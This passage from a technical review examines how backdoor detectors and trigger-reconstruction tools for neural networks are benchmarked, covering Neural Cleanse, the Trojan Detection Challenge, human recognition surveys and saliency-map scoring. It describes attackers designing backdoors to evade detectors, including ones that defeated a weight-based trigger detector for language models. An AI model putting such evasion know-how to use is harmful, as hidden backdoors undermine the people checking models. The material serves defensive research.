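| Noise level | – | 8.0 |
| Number of noise samples | – | 8.0 |

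ICSI's detector was almost perfect when the team varied the last two of its settings, but it misjudged about a fifth of the models on average when they varied the number of features. Purdue's detector was steadier. Its noise settings seem to have made no difference, since it misjudged eight models at every value.

The leaderboard shows how a detector performs after its developers have tuned its settings using labelled models. A user without such models could get much worse results from the same detector. The experiment covers only two detectors on one task, so it can't show how common ICSI's pattern is.

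### Tests on unfamiliar backdoors

Studies outside TrojAI also found that detectors perform poorly on models unlike those they were developed on. *BEAGLE* (2023) shows that trigger inversion may work for one attack but fail for another when the defender doesn't know how the attack works. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) used familiar attacks but varied how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor. Benchmarks mostly use typical training settings, and one detector's accuracy on a data set fell from 100% to 0% with settings outside that range.

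Some detectors send test inputs to a model and classify its responses. According to *ArcGen* (2025), responses to the same inputs vary so much between network designs that a detector trained on some designs has difficulty with others.

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its scenario, an authority requests a model from a provider and checks it for a backdoor, using models that it backdoored itself to set the detection threshold. The method stayed accurate in most cases when the provider used a different attack from the authority's. However, the attacks were an ordinary one and an adaptive one at different strengths, and switching between these is a smaller change than introducing a wholly new kind of trigger.

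A researcher can make such tests more convincing by finalizing the detector before creating the new backdoors. Khilar (2026) did this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, with a method that uses only the weights to rank words by how strongly fine-tuning changed a language model's response to them. The method's top candidate was part of the real trigger phrase for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. But when Khilar changed the training recipe, an early version of the statistic wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes eliminated these false alarms.

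### Attackers who adapt

Most of these tests use backdoors that were not designed to defeat a particular detector. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition between attackers and defenders. Its organisers trained thousands of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, photographs and traffic signs, and made the backdoors harder to detect than standard ones. Some triggers were patches and others covered the whole image.

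In the detection track, teams had to separate clean from backdoored networks. This track used 3,000 networks, divided equally between training, validation and test sets. The target-label track used 2,000 networks that all had backdoors, and teams had to name the label that each trigger produced. (A further track asked them to reconstruct the trigger's location and shape.)

In the evasive track, teams instead tried to hide backdoors from detectors. Each team submitted 200 backdoored digit classifiers whose triggers had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers ran three detectors on them and recorded the highest AUC, so a lower score was better for the attacker. Standard backdoors scored 0.94, and the organisers' own evasive backdoors scored 0.74. The winning entry scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

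This score was flawed because it rewarded teams for pushing the AUC of the two detectors with fixed rules below 0.5. A detector with an AUC of 0.3 consistently ranks models the wrong way round, so reversing its answers gives an AUC of 0.7. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' evasive backdoors after allowing for this. The third detector, MNTD, fell to chance level even though the organisers trained it on the submitted networks.

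For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make new backdoored networks and invited defenders to find them.

| Test | Best existing detector | Best competition entry |
|---|---:|---:|
| Detection track (AUC) | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| Target-label track (accuracy) | 56% | 98.6% |
| Final round, with evasive backdoors (AUC) | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the final round, two of the three existing detectors performed at chance level, but two new entries perfectly separated backdoored networks from clean ones. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a backdoor that evades existing detectors may still be easy for a new one to detect. The winners of the detection track and one of the two entries with perfect results in the final round used classifiers that work directly on the networks' weights.

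Detection results depend heavily on whether attackers or defenders get to adapt last. In the evasive track, attackers could design their networks around known detectors, whereas in the final round, defenders could develop new detectors for one known method of attack on small digit classifiers. A perfect score in that round doesn't show that the same detector would catch a new attack method.

Tests by detectors' own developers also show that attackers can evade detection. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) tested its detector against two adaptive attacks, using 240 backdoored models for each, and reports that both could evade it to some extent. Khilar tested the word-ranking method against several attackers. It still found part of the trigger in most models when the attacker avoided changing the layers it reads. Against two attackers who did more to suppress the evidence,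 it failed on all 16 models in one test and on every model in the other. These attackers evaded the method without making the backdoor less reliable. Khilar's models were small and the task was synthetic, but publishing these failures makes the earlier result of 14 out of 14 much easier to interpret.

Backdoor detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar reviews proofs that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build some kinds of network so that no efficient test of the weights reveals the backdoor. The proofs apply to attackers who construct the weights directly. Poisoning the training data gives an attacker less control, and Khilar cites an argument that a defender with the weights can reconstruct any backdoor a model can learn this way. Most benchmark models got their backdoors from poisoned data, so even a perfect score on them is no evidence that a detector would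 find the kind of backdoor the proofs describe.

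## Scoring triggers that a tool reconstructs

A detector that returns only a probability gives the user little to check. A reconstructed trigger is easier to test, because the user can stamp it on new images and see what the model does. A benchmark builder can also compare it with the planted trigger, but first has to decide what counts as a match.

### How Neural Cleanse finds a trigger

Neural Cleanse is the trigger inversion method that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each label yₜ, it looks for the mask M and pattern Δ that minimise

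Σ ℓ(F(x′), yₜ) + λ · |M|

where the sum runs over a set of clean images, x′ is one of them with the pattern stamped on it, and F and ℓ are again the model and its error on one image. The first part is small when the stamped images get the label yₜ. The second part is a charge for size, since |M| is the sum of the mask's values, and λ sets how heavy the charge is. Without it, the search could simply paint a tench over the whole photograph.

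The mask can take any value between 0 and 1 because a gradient-based search has to change it in small steps. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the final pattern flips the model's classification of more than 99% of the images.

The search produces one mask for each label, and an outlier rule then decides whether any of them is suspiciously small. Suppose a model reads handwritten digits and the ten masks have these (invented) sizes:

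| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mask size | 85 | 98 | 74 | 79 | 14 | 81 | 90 | 60 | 68 | 94 |
| Distance from the median | 5 | 18 | 6 | 1 | 66 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 12 | 14 |

The median size is 80, and the median distance from it is 11. Multiplying 11 by 1.4826 gives 16.3, which would estimate the standard deviation if the sizes followed a normal distribution. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 16.3. The rule flags a label if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Digit 4 has an index of 4.0, so the rule flags it as the target label. Digit 7, the next smallest, has an index of 1.2. The rule uses medians because one extreme value has little effect on them. The outlier inflates the ordinary standard deviation to 24, so digit 4 is only 2.5 standard deviations below the mean.

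The rule compares labels only with each other, so it can flag a mask that isn't especially small. If the ten mask sizes were 70, 76, 78, 79, 80, 80, 81, 82, 84 and 85, the smallest would have an index of 3.4, although it is only an eighth below the median. If sizes are normally distributed, each label of a clean model has about a 2.3% chance of falling below the cut-off, so the rule would also flag about one in five clean ten-label models by chance.

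Wang and colleagues' own results were better. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean versions stayed below 2. But in a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the rule flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked. Under a normal distribution, chance would produce about 29 such flags, though the clean version of the model had none. Wang and colleagues regard these flags as useful warnings, because the flagged labels are easier to attack than others.

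*TABOR* (2019), a successor to Neural Cleanse, adds terms to the objective that penalise implausible patterns. It reports that the earlier technique raised false alarms and missed backdoors, particularly when the trigger's size, shape and location varied.

### Overlap, attack success and recognition

One way to grade a reconstruction is to measure how much its mask overlaps the planted trigger's mask. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two masks share, divided by the area they cover together. Two 4-by-4 squares that are one pixel apart in both directions share 9 pixels and cover 23, so their IoU is 0.39. *TrojanZoo* calls the same measure mask Jaccard similarity and counts every pixel where the mask isn't zero. This can give masks with fractional values low scores. If a reconstructed mask has small nonzero values across a whole 28-by-28 image, its IoU with a 16-pixel trigger is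 0.02, however well its largest values match the trigger.

The second measure is attack success, tested by stamping the reconstructed trigger on images that the search did not use. As with planted triggers, it helps to repeat the test on a clean model.

The third is recognition, meaning whether a person who looks at the reconstruction can tell what the trigger is.

A pattern can pass one of these tests and fail another. The following invented reconstructions are for the model that labels any photograph with a 20-by-20 yellow square in the bottom right corner "tench":

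| Reconstruction | IoU | Attack success | Recognition |
|---|---:|---|---|
| One quarter of the square, when that quarter is all the model responds to | 0.25 | High | Partial |
| A blue square in the right place, when the model responds only to yellow | 1.00 | Low | Right shape, wrong colour |
| Coloured static in the top left corner that exploits a different weakness | 0.00 | High | None |
| The right square in the wrong corner, when the model responds only in the right one | 0.00 | Low | Good |

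IoU ignores colour entirely, and attack success ignores what the pattern looks like.

Wang and colleagues compared six reconstructed triggers with the planted ones. All six had an attack success rate above 97.5%, slightly higher than the planted triggers achieved. This is expected because the search optimises for attack success. The reconstructed triggers differed much more from the planted ones in size. The last column below is the reconstructed size divided by the planted size, which is roughly the IoU if the reconstruction lies wholly inside the planted trigger.

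| Model | Planted size | Reconstructed size | Best possible IoU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.75 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.92 |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 | 0.91 |
| Faces of 65 people | 576 | 171.1 | 0.30 |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.09 |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.16 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place and looked roughly like the original. In the last two, it was in the wrong place and looked different, so the real overlap is even lower than the table suggests. The attack used on these two models has a trigger designed to excite particular neurons. Wang and colleagues think that this also affects other neurons, so that a wider range of patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search returns the smallest of these patterns.

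They also measured the activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the backdoor. In the last two models, the reconstruction activated these neurons about half as strongly as the real trigger did, but still several times as strongly as clean images. By this measure, the tool had found the right backdoor, even though its reconstructions would fail on an overlap score.

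Which grade matters depends on what the user wants to do next. A defender who repairs a model by retraining it on correctly labelled images stamped with the reconstructed trigger needs a pattern that activates the backdoor, whatever it looks like. Someone who wants to know whether the attacker used a sticker or a pair of glasses needs a recognisable pattern. In *Isolate Trigger*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that researchers have paid less attention to the precision of reconstructions than to detection and repair. They report that precision, detection and repair improve together, which would make overlap with the real trigger a useful measure even for someone who only wants to repair the model.

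Sun and colleagues found that when Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger in a face recognition model, it tends to produce a face instead. If the target label is Hugh Jackman, adding some of Jackman's features to a photograph of Leonardo DiCaprio can also produce that label. Sun and colleagues' own method pushes images away from their original class instead of towards a chosen target, so it should be less likely to produce the target's face.

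### The trigger-synthesis track

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge graded reconstructions by IoU alone. Mazeika and colleagues gave teams 500 backdoored image classifiers with the true trigger masks, another 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. Every trigger was a rectangular patch of random coloured pixels, with a different size and position in each network. Teams had to submit only the mask, not the pattern, and the challenge didn't test the reconstructions by stamping them on new images.

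| Entry | IoU |
|---|---:|
| HRI | 28.4% |
| PurdueRutgers | 28.1% |
| Exness | 11.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 6.6% |
| MNTD, adapted to predict a box | 5.5% |

A team could average an IoU of about 28% by always predicting a 6-by-6 square that is two pixels off in both directions from a true trigger of the same size, since the two squares would share 16 pixels and cover 56 in total. It could also get that average from a mix of near-perfect masks and complete misses. Mazeika and colleagues say the winner's masks overlapped with the true trigger most of the time, while MNTD's often did not.

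These were by far the weakest results of the competition. HRI, which won this track, also won the target-label track with a nearly perfect score, so it usually identified the label the backdoor produced but not the trigger's exact location.

A perfect score may not be possible, because an attack can accidentally create triggers besides the planted one, and a tool that finds one of those gets no credit. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by training the networks to behave normally when a wrong trigger was present, which ties the backdoor more closely to the planted trigger. Most networks that attackers make would lack this extra training, so IoU scores on them would be harder to interpret.

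### Asking people what the trigger is

A test of recognition needs triggers that people can describe, unlike random coloured pixels. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve such triggers in a single ImageNet classifier, a ResNet-50.

| Type | Triggers | How the trigger gets into an image | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
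| Patch | Smiley emoji, clownfish, green star, strawberry | Pasted in at a random place | 92–98% |
| Style | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | The whole photograph takes on this texture | 82–100% |
| Natural object | Fork, apple, sandwich, doughnut | The photograph already contains the object | 31–43% |

For example, the network labels a picture "bullfrog" if it contains a smiley emoji and "cicada" if it contains a fork. Half the patches and styles work on any photograph, while the others work on only one class. The green star makes the network label wallets as orangutans but should not affect other objects. Casper and colleagues blurred the edges of the patches so that the network couldn't just learn to look for sharp edges. They poisoned one image in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each natural object. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9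 percentage points.

They then tested nine tools that create pictures of what might cause a given label, without needing any image that contains the trigger. One was *TABOR*. Four used feature visualisation, which looks for an image that strongly activates a neuron. Two of these four used the target label's output neuron, and two used neurons inside the network. In each pair, one version built the image from waves (Fourier) and the other used a small pattern-drawing network (CPPN). The sixth tool was adversarial patches.

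The other three start from an image generator so that the results look more like real things. Two of them are called robust feature-level adversaries; one adjusts the generator's internal values, and the other retrains the generator. The last, SNAFUE, takes such artificial patches and searches 265,457 pieces of real photographs for those the classifier represents most similarly.

Each tool produced 100 pictures per trigger, and Casper and colleagues kept the ten that best achieved the tool's own objective. Participants saw these ten and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. A hundred people took the survey for each tool, and another hundred saw the pictures from all nine tools together. No one took more than one survey. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each type.

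| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All twelve |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *TABOR* | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Feature visualisation, output neuron, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
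| Feature-level adversaries, adjusted generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversaries, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The three tools that use a generator did best on natural-object triggers, even though these backdoors worked less than half the time. People can evidently recognise a trigger even when its backdoor is unreliable. Every tool failed on style triggers. Participants who saw all nine sets of pictures chose the right style only 8% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

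Results vary widely between individual triggers. With the adjusted generator, 98% of participants recognised the fork, but only 1% did with the retrained generator. For the strawberry, the figures were 10% with the adjusted generator and 69% with the retrained one. One trigger can therefore move a tool's average for that trigger type by more than 20 points, and the order of the top few tools could easily change with a different set of triggers.

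Casper and colleagues also tested SNAFUE more directly by adding the four real trigger patches to its collection of photographs. SNAFUE ranked the correct patch among its top ten in only two of the four cases.

Surveying people is expensive, so Casper and colleagues tried replacing human participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP did worse, and the researchers concluded that human trials were still the best standard.

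### What a multiple-choice test can overstate

A participant only has to decide which of eight options the pictures resemble most. *TABOR*'s pictures looked essentially like random noise, yet 47% of participants correctly chose the strawberry and 45% the jellybeans. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to look more like the right option than the others. *TABOR*'s score of 27% on styles, the highest in the table, is therefore weak evidence that it reconstructed any of the styles.

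Lucky guesses also raise every score. If some participants know the answer and the rest choose at random among the eight options, a score of p means that (p − 1/8) / (7/8) of them knew it. A score of 49% then means that about 42% knew. But this correction may be inaccurate, because the *TABOR* results suggest that participants who don't know the answer choose some options more often than others.

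The larger difference from practice is that the survey's list of options includes the trigger. An investigator with a suspicious model has no such list and may not know whether there is a trigger at all. Casper and colleagues add that planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary faults. In one respect the survey could be too strict, because they picked wrong options that were similar to the right one in colour or meaning. A vague picture might be enough to tell a strawberry from a bicycle but not from another red fruit.

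### Saliency methods on the same triggers

Casper and colleagues gave 16 attribution methods an easier task, with images that already contained one of the patches. They measured the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each attribution map and the trigger mask. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the classifier.

Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Plain gradients, feature ablation, feature permutation, LIME and a method based on Shapley values (the game theory behind SHAP) were modestly better on average. The other ten methods, including integrated gradients and a version of Grad-CAM, did not beat it on average. A map that does no better than an edge detector provides little evidence about what the classifier used. Occlusion's success may partly reflect the size of the patches, which covered 8% of the image. Casper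 and colleagues point out that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and combinations of several.

### The 2024 competition

The same classifier became the subject of a competition at the 2024 conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). Entrants had to help people beat 49% in the survey. This was the score for all nine tools together, and the best single tool had reached 47%. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry set a new record. It was RFLA-Gen2, a refined version of the retrained generator. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, the competition's results page, ranks three other entries behind it:

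- FEUD reconstructs a patch, has CLIP describe it in words, and uses an image generator to redraw it more clearly.
- TextCAVs produces words instead of pictures. It measures how sensitive the classifier is to thousands of concepts and lists those that matter more to the backdoored classifier than to a clean one.
- Prototype Generation creates images that the classifier strongly associates with the target label, with few assumptions about what they should look like.

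The twelve triggers were public, so entrants could adjust their tools until the known answers appeared. A second challenge avoided this by asking entrants to identify four secret triggers, all natural objects, in the same classifier. Entrants had one guess at each, with no options to choose from. The challenge received five entries.

| Secret trigger | Target label | Attack success rate | Wrong guesses |
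|---|---|---:|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | 24% | None |
| Carrot | Drum | 32% | Barrel, basket |
| Chair | Coho salmon | 18% | White dog |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | 40% | Boxing gloves, Christmas tree |

RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs led to the right answer for all four, FEUD and Prototype Generation for three, and SNAFUE for one. This is stronger evidence than the survey because the entrants had no list of answers to choose from. However, they were specialists who could use any method, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary user would do as well.

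In some of the wrong guesses, the tools may have found ordinary evidence for the target label, since boxing gloves often appear beside punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Prototype Generation reports the same difficulty, as a label's natural features tended to obscure the trigger. RFLA-Gen2 and TextCAVs both compared the suspect classifier with a clean one, which helps to remove such features. A clean version is easy to get when the original is a public ImageNet model, but a user may not have one for a suspicious download.

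In the competition report, Casper and colleagues conclude that several tools can now help people find patch and natural-object triggers, but that style triggers are still either very hard to interpret with current methods or too obscure for survey participants to identify.

### Newer reconstructions

Later research has continued to look for triggers that resemble real things. *DISTIL* (2025) argues that the usual search over individual pixels often produces adversarial noise, which causes false alarms on clean models. Its method instead searches with a diffusion model, which generates images from noise, and needs no clean training images.

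*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) describes a method for finding trigger objects that an attacker could use in front of a camera. On 10 backdoored and 10 clean networks, the method had an AUC of 0.82. At one cut-off it caught 94% of the backdoored networks and named the right target label 90% of the time, but it also flagged half of the clean networks. The paper's explanation is that these clean networks have accidental backdoors. If so, the triggers reconstructed from them would pass a test of attack success, but nobody could score their overlap with a planted trigger because there was none.

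Image generators can also have backdoors, where the trigger makes the generator produce a picture the attacker chose. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) grades reconstructions of these triggers by their attack success and their distance from the true trigger. Unlike IoU, distance increases when a reconstruction has the wrong colour. The study's method, PureDiffusion, did better than two earlier methods on both measures.

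Scores for reconstructed triggers matter less if the tool starts from the wrong target label. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs triggers in models such as CLIP that learn to match images with text. It reports that its reconstructions had about the same attack success as the original triggers. It also reports that they had the right layout, with patches in the bottom right corner and triggers from three whole-image attacks spread across the image. But InverTune first estimates the target label using a small adversarial patch. To test this step, *GARD* (2026) took an attack whose target was "banana" and replaced its patch with a pattern over the whole image. The new trigger worked 94% of the time, but InverTune most often identified the target as "screen" (73%) and hardly ever as "banana". GARD is a rival defence, and it tested only one specially modified attack here. Still, a benchmark would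 miss this failure if it gave the tool the correct target label in advance or graded only the reconstructions for that label.

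## Scoring saliency maps by overlap with the trigger

Attribution methods receive images that already contain the trigger, so a benchmark only has to check whether their saliency maps highlight it. Lin and colleagues built such a benchmark in 2020 and published it at a conference in 2021. They scored the maps automatically rather than by eye.

Their 36 backdoored models are twelve versions each of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network. Half the models have one target label and a grey square trigger with sides of 20, 40 or 60 pixels. Each of the others has eight target labels and eight triggers, one per label, which differ in colour, shape or texture. In both halves, the trigger is always in the bottom right corner for some models and in a random place for others.

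Five of the seven methods are plain backpropagation, Grad-CAM, occlusion, feature ablation and LIME. The sixth, guided backpropagation, discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, which gives a cleaner map than plain backpropagation. The seventh, guided Grad-CAM, multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, so a region stays bright only if both maps highlight it.

Some of the backdoors were weak. The grey squares worked on at least 91% of images for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but one AlexNet model with eight shapes had an attack success rate of only 36%. AlexNet's clean accuracy also fell, from 57% to between 41% and 50%. To keep such failures out of the scores, Lin and colleagues drew 100 ImageNet photographs and used only those that the model classified correctly without the trigger and misclassified with it.

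### From a heat map to a rectangle

Lin and colleagues made the saliency maps comparable with the trigger masks by reducing each map to a rectangle:

1. They ran the attribution method on a triggered image to explain the target label.
2. They applied a fixed threshold to the map, which left only the high-scoring pixels.
3. They ran Canny, a standard edge detector. It blurs the map slightly to remove noise, measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel, thins the result to fine lines and keeps the lines that hang together.
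4. They drew the smallest rectangle that contained every remaining edge.

The rectangle is the method's estimate of where the trigger is. It has to contain every edge, so a single bright spot far from the trigger can stretch it across most of the image. The procedure also can't handle an image with two triggers, because it would draw one rectangle around both.

Lin and colleagues then computed four scores. IoU measures how much the method's rectangle overlaps the rectangle around the true trigger. For the recovering rate, they replaced the pixels inside the method's rectangle with those from the original photograph and counted how often the model returned to the correct label. The recovering difference is the number of pixels that still differ from the original after this repair, divided by the number of non-zero pixels in the original, so lower is better. Computation cost is the average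 time needed to make one map.

Suppose the trigger is a 20-by-20 square in a 224-by-224 photograph that has no pure black pixels. Three possible rectangles would score as follows:

| Rectangle | IoU | Trigger removed | Recovering difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 by 30, covering the trigger | 400/900 = 0.44 | All | 0 |
| 20 by 10, inside the trigger | 200/400 = 0.50 | Half | 0.004 |
| The whole photograph | 400/50,176 = 0.01 | All | 0 |

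The 20-by-10 rectangle has a higher IoU than the 30-by-30 one, although it leaves half the trigger in place. Its recovering rate depends on whether the remaining half still activates the backdoor. Lin and colleagues introduced the recovering rate partly because they had noticed that a model may not rely on the whole trigger.

But the recovering rate and the recovering difference have the opposite weakness. Replacing an unaltered pixel with itself changes nothing, so neither score penalises a rectangle for being too large. A useless method that always marked the entire photograph would get a perfect score on both, and IoU is the only one of the three that would reveal the problem.

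The repair also uses the original photograph, which a defender of a real system wouldn't have. The defender would have to fill the removed area with invented pixels, and even a small leftover piece of the trigger could cause the wrong output. A high recovering rate therefore overstates how well a saliency map would work for cleaning suspicious images.

### Which method did best

No method had the highest IoU on all 36 models. The table gives each method's simple average of the published scores across these models and the number of models on which it came first. The counts add up to 37 because two methods tied on one model.

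| Method | Average IoU | Highest IoU | Average recovering rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 11 models | 70% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 4 | 68% |
| Plain backpropagation | 0.44 | 6 | 76% |
| Occlusion | 0.44 | 10 | 72% |
| Feature ablation | 0.42 | 2 | 77% |
| LIME | 0.39 | 2 | 89% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.30 | 2 | 64% |

The best method depended heavily on the network. Plain backpropagation ranked first six times, all on AlexNet, while guided Grad-CAM ranked first eleven times, all on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A researcher who tested only one network could easily have recommended the wrong method for the others.

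According to the paper's abstract, only one of the seven methods can uncover the whole trigger. That method is LIME, and the claim fits its recovering rate much better than its IoU. LIME had the best recovering rate, or tied for it, on 8 of the 18 models with a grey square and 14 of the 18 with eight triggers. It reached 100% on ten of the eight-trigger models, though the paper's text says "almost all". But its average IoU never exceeded 0.70 on any model, and it came sixth of seven overall.

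LIME's rectangles were evidently often too large. On the models with triggers of different shapes, its IoU was between 0.13 and 0.18, yet repairing the marked area restored the correct label 93% of the time on average. If a rectangle covers the whole trigger and has an IoU of 0.17, it must be about six times the trigger's size. Grad-CAM showed the same pattern on ResNet-50 with a 20-by-20 square in the corner, where it had an IoU of 0.16 and a recovering rate of 100%. Lin and colleagues show an image on which LIME's rectangle matched a 40-by-40 trigger perfectly, but the average IoUs are too low for this to have been typical. The scores do support the claim that LIME's rectangle contained enough of the trigger to disable it more often than any other method's did.

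Small differences between the methods mean little, since at most 100 images contributed to each score, and in two cases probably far fewer. For VGG-16 with randomly placed shapes, all seven recovering rates are multiples of 1/4, which suggests that only four images counted. For ResNet-50 with the same triggers, they are all multiples of 1/7 (0.14, 0.43, 0.86 and 1.00), which suggests that only seven did. Guided backpropagation's highest IoU in the benchmark, 0.75, comes from that VGG-16 model.

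The perturbation methods were also much slower. Feature ablation took more than 75 seconds per map on VGG-16 with a mid-range graphics processor, so mapping 100 images on each of the twelve VGG-16 models would take about 25 hours. Gradient-based methods need only about one backward pass through the network.

### How the trigger's properties changed the scores

The next table shows the average recovering rate by trigger size for the models with a grey square, and the average IoU by location for all 36 models.

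| Method | 20 by 20 | 40 by 40 | 60 by 60 | IoU, corner | IoU, random place |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain backpropagation | 75% | 73% | 74% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 80% | 71% | 68% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Grad-CAM | 67% | 64% | 47% | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 76% | 75% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Occlusion | 82% | 45% | 48% | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Feature ablation | 80% | 72% | 61% | 0.49 | 0.36 |
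| LIME | 94% | 84% | 67% | 0.45 | 0.33 |

Larger triggers were harder to remove for every method except plain backpropagation. For the perturbation methods, this is probably because a large trigger is redundant. If occlusion hides a third of a 60-by-60 square, the other two thirds may still produce the target label, so the output hardly changes and the hidden part appears unimportant. For VGG-16, Lin and colleagues found that plain backpropagation marked only the area around a large trigger's edges, and the repaired image often kept the target label. IoU shows no such trend with trigger size. LIME's average IoU, for example, was 0.44, 0.42 and 0.43 for the three sizes.

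Lin and colleagues base their conclusion about trigger size mainly on the recovering difference, which rose as the triggers grew. This is weak evidence, because the score measures leftover pixels as a share of the whole photograph. A method that always missed exactly half the trigger would have a recovering difference of 0.004 for a 20-by-20 square and 0.036 for a 60-by-60 one. The recovering rate is better evidence for the same conclusion.

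Random placement hurt occlusion, feature ablation and LIME, but made little difference to most of the gradient methods and even helped guided backpropagation. Nine of occlusion's ten first places came from triggers in the corner. Occlusion and feature ablation both divide the image into fixed pieces, and a randomly placed trigger usually overlaps several of them. The corner position may therefore have favored both methods because it matched their default settings. Lin and colleagues note that other settings might have given better results. LIME's recovering rate, unlike its IoU, was the same for both placements, at 89%, because its rectangles still covered the trigger but included more background.

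The benchmark is less informative about colour, shape and texture. LIME's average IoU was 0.55 on models whose eight triggers differed in colour, 0.31 where they differed in texture and 0.17 where they differed in shape. Guided Grad-CAM's average ranged only from 0.47 to 0.59, and occlusion's from 0.49 to 0.54. But each score is an average over all eight triggers in a model, so it doesn't show whether a red square is easier to find than a blue one, or a striped square easier than a plain one.

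These models are also hard to compare with those with grey squares, because the paper gives the size of the eight triggers as 60 by 60 pixels in one place and 20 by 20 in another. The benchmark's code, which yslin013 posted as *evalxai*, doesn't show which size is correct, because it accepts sides of 20, 40 or 60 for every kind of trigger.

### A change of scoring that reverses the ranking

In *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark*, Ya, Li and colleagues (2024) argued that the scoring method caused some of these results, and they changed it in three ways.

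Lin and colleagues had ignored the sign of the gradients for some methods but not for others, so the first change Ya and colleagues made was to use absolute values for all of them. An important pixel can have a negative gradient, which means that making the pixel brighter would lower the score of the target label. This is expected for a black pixel in a black-and-white trigger.

Second, they replaced the fixed threshold with a fixed number of pixels. If the trigger has M pixels, they take the M highest-scoring pixels in the map. They also dropped the rectangle and computed IoU directly from those pixels, which matters most for triggers with a complicated outline.

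With these rules, a method can no longer gain or lose by marking too large or too small an area. If k of the M selected pixels belong to the trigger, the two regions share k pixels and cover 2M − k together, so

IoU = k / (2M − k).

If a saliency map selects nine pixels for a nine-pixel trigger, its IoU is 8/10 = 0.80 when eight are correct and 5/13 = 0.38 when five are correct. The score falls quickly with errors, so a map of the same size as the trigger scores only one third when half its pixels are correct.

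Ya and colleagues compared the original and revised scoring on eight backdoored ResNet-18 models, four trained on CIFAR-10 and four on German traffic signs. The triggers were a small white square and a compass-like pattern, each placed either in the corner or at a random position. The table gives each method's rank by IoU, averaged over the four triggers, where 1 is best and 7 worst.

| Method | CIFAR-10, original | CIFAR-10, revised | Traffic signs, original | Traffic signs, revised |
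|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | 6.25 | 1.00 | 6.50 | 1.25 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 4.50 | 3.75 | 5.00 |
| Plain backpropagation | 5.25 | 4.75 | 2.75 | 4.50 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3.00 | 4.75 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 | 7.00 | 6.50 | 7.00 |

LIME went from joint last to first on CIFAR-10, although the models were the same. Its IoU for the white square in the corner rose from 0.002 to 0.979. Grad-CAM ranked at the bottom under both systems.

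### Why the threshold matters so much

Ya and colleagues say that replacing the threshold had the largest effect of the three changes. Their table reports only the combined effect of all three, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but an invented example shows how a threshold could lower the score this much. Suppose a map gives the nine pixels of a trigger scores between 0.3 and 0.4, gives one stray pixel elsewhere a score of 1, and scores everything else near zero. A threshold of 0.5 keeps only the stray pixel, so the IoU is 0. Taking the nine highest-scoring pixels from the same map keeps the stray pixel and eight from the trigger, for an IoU of 0.80.

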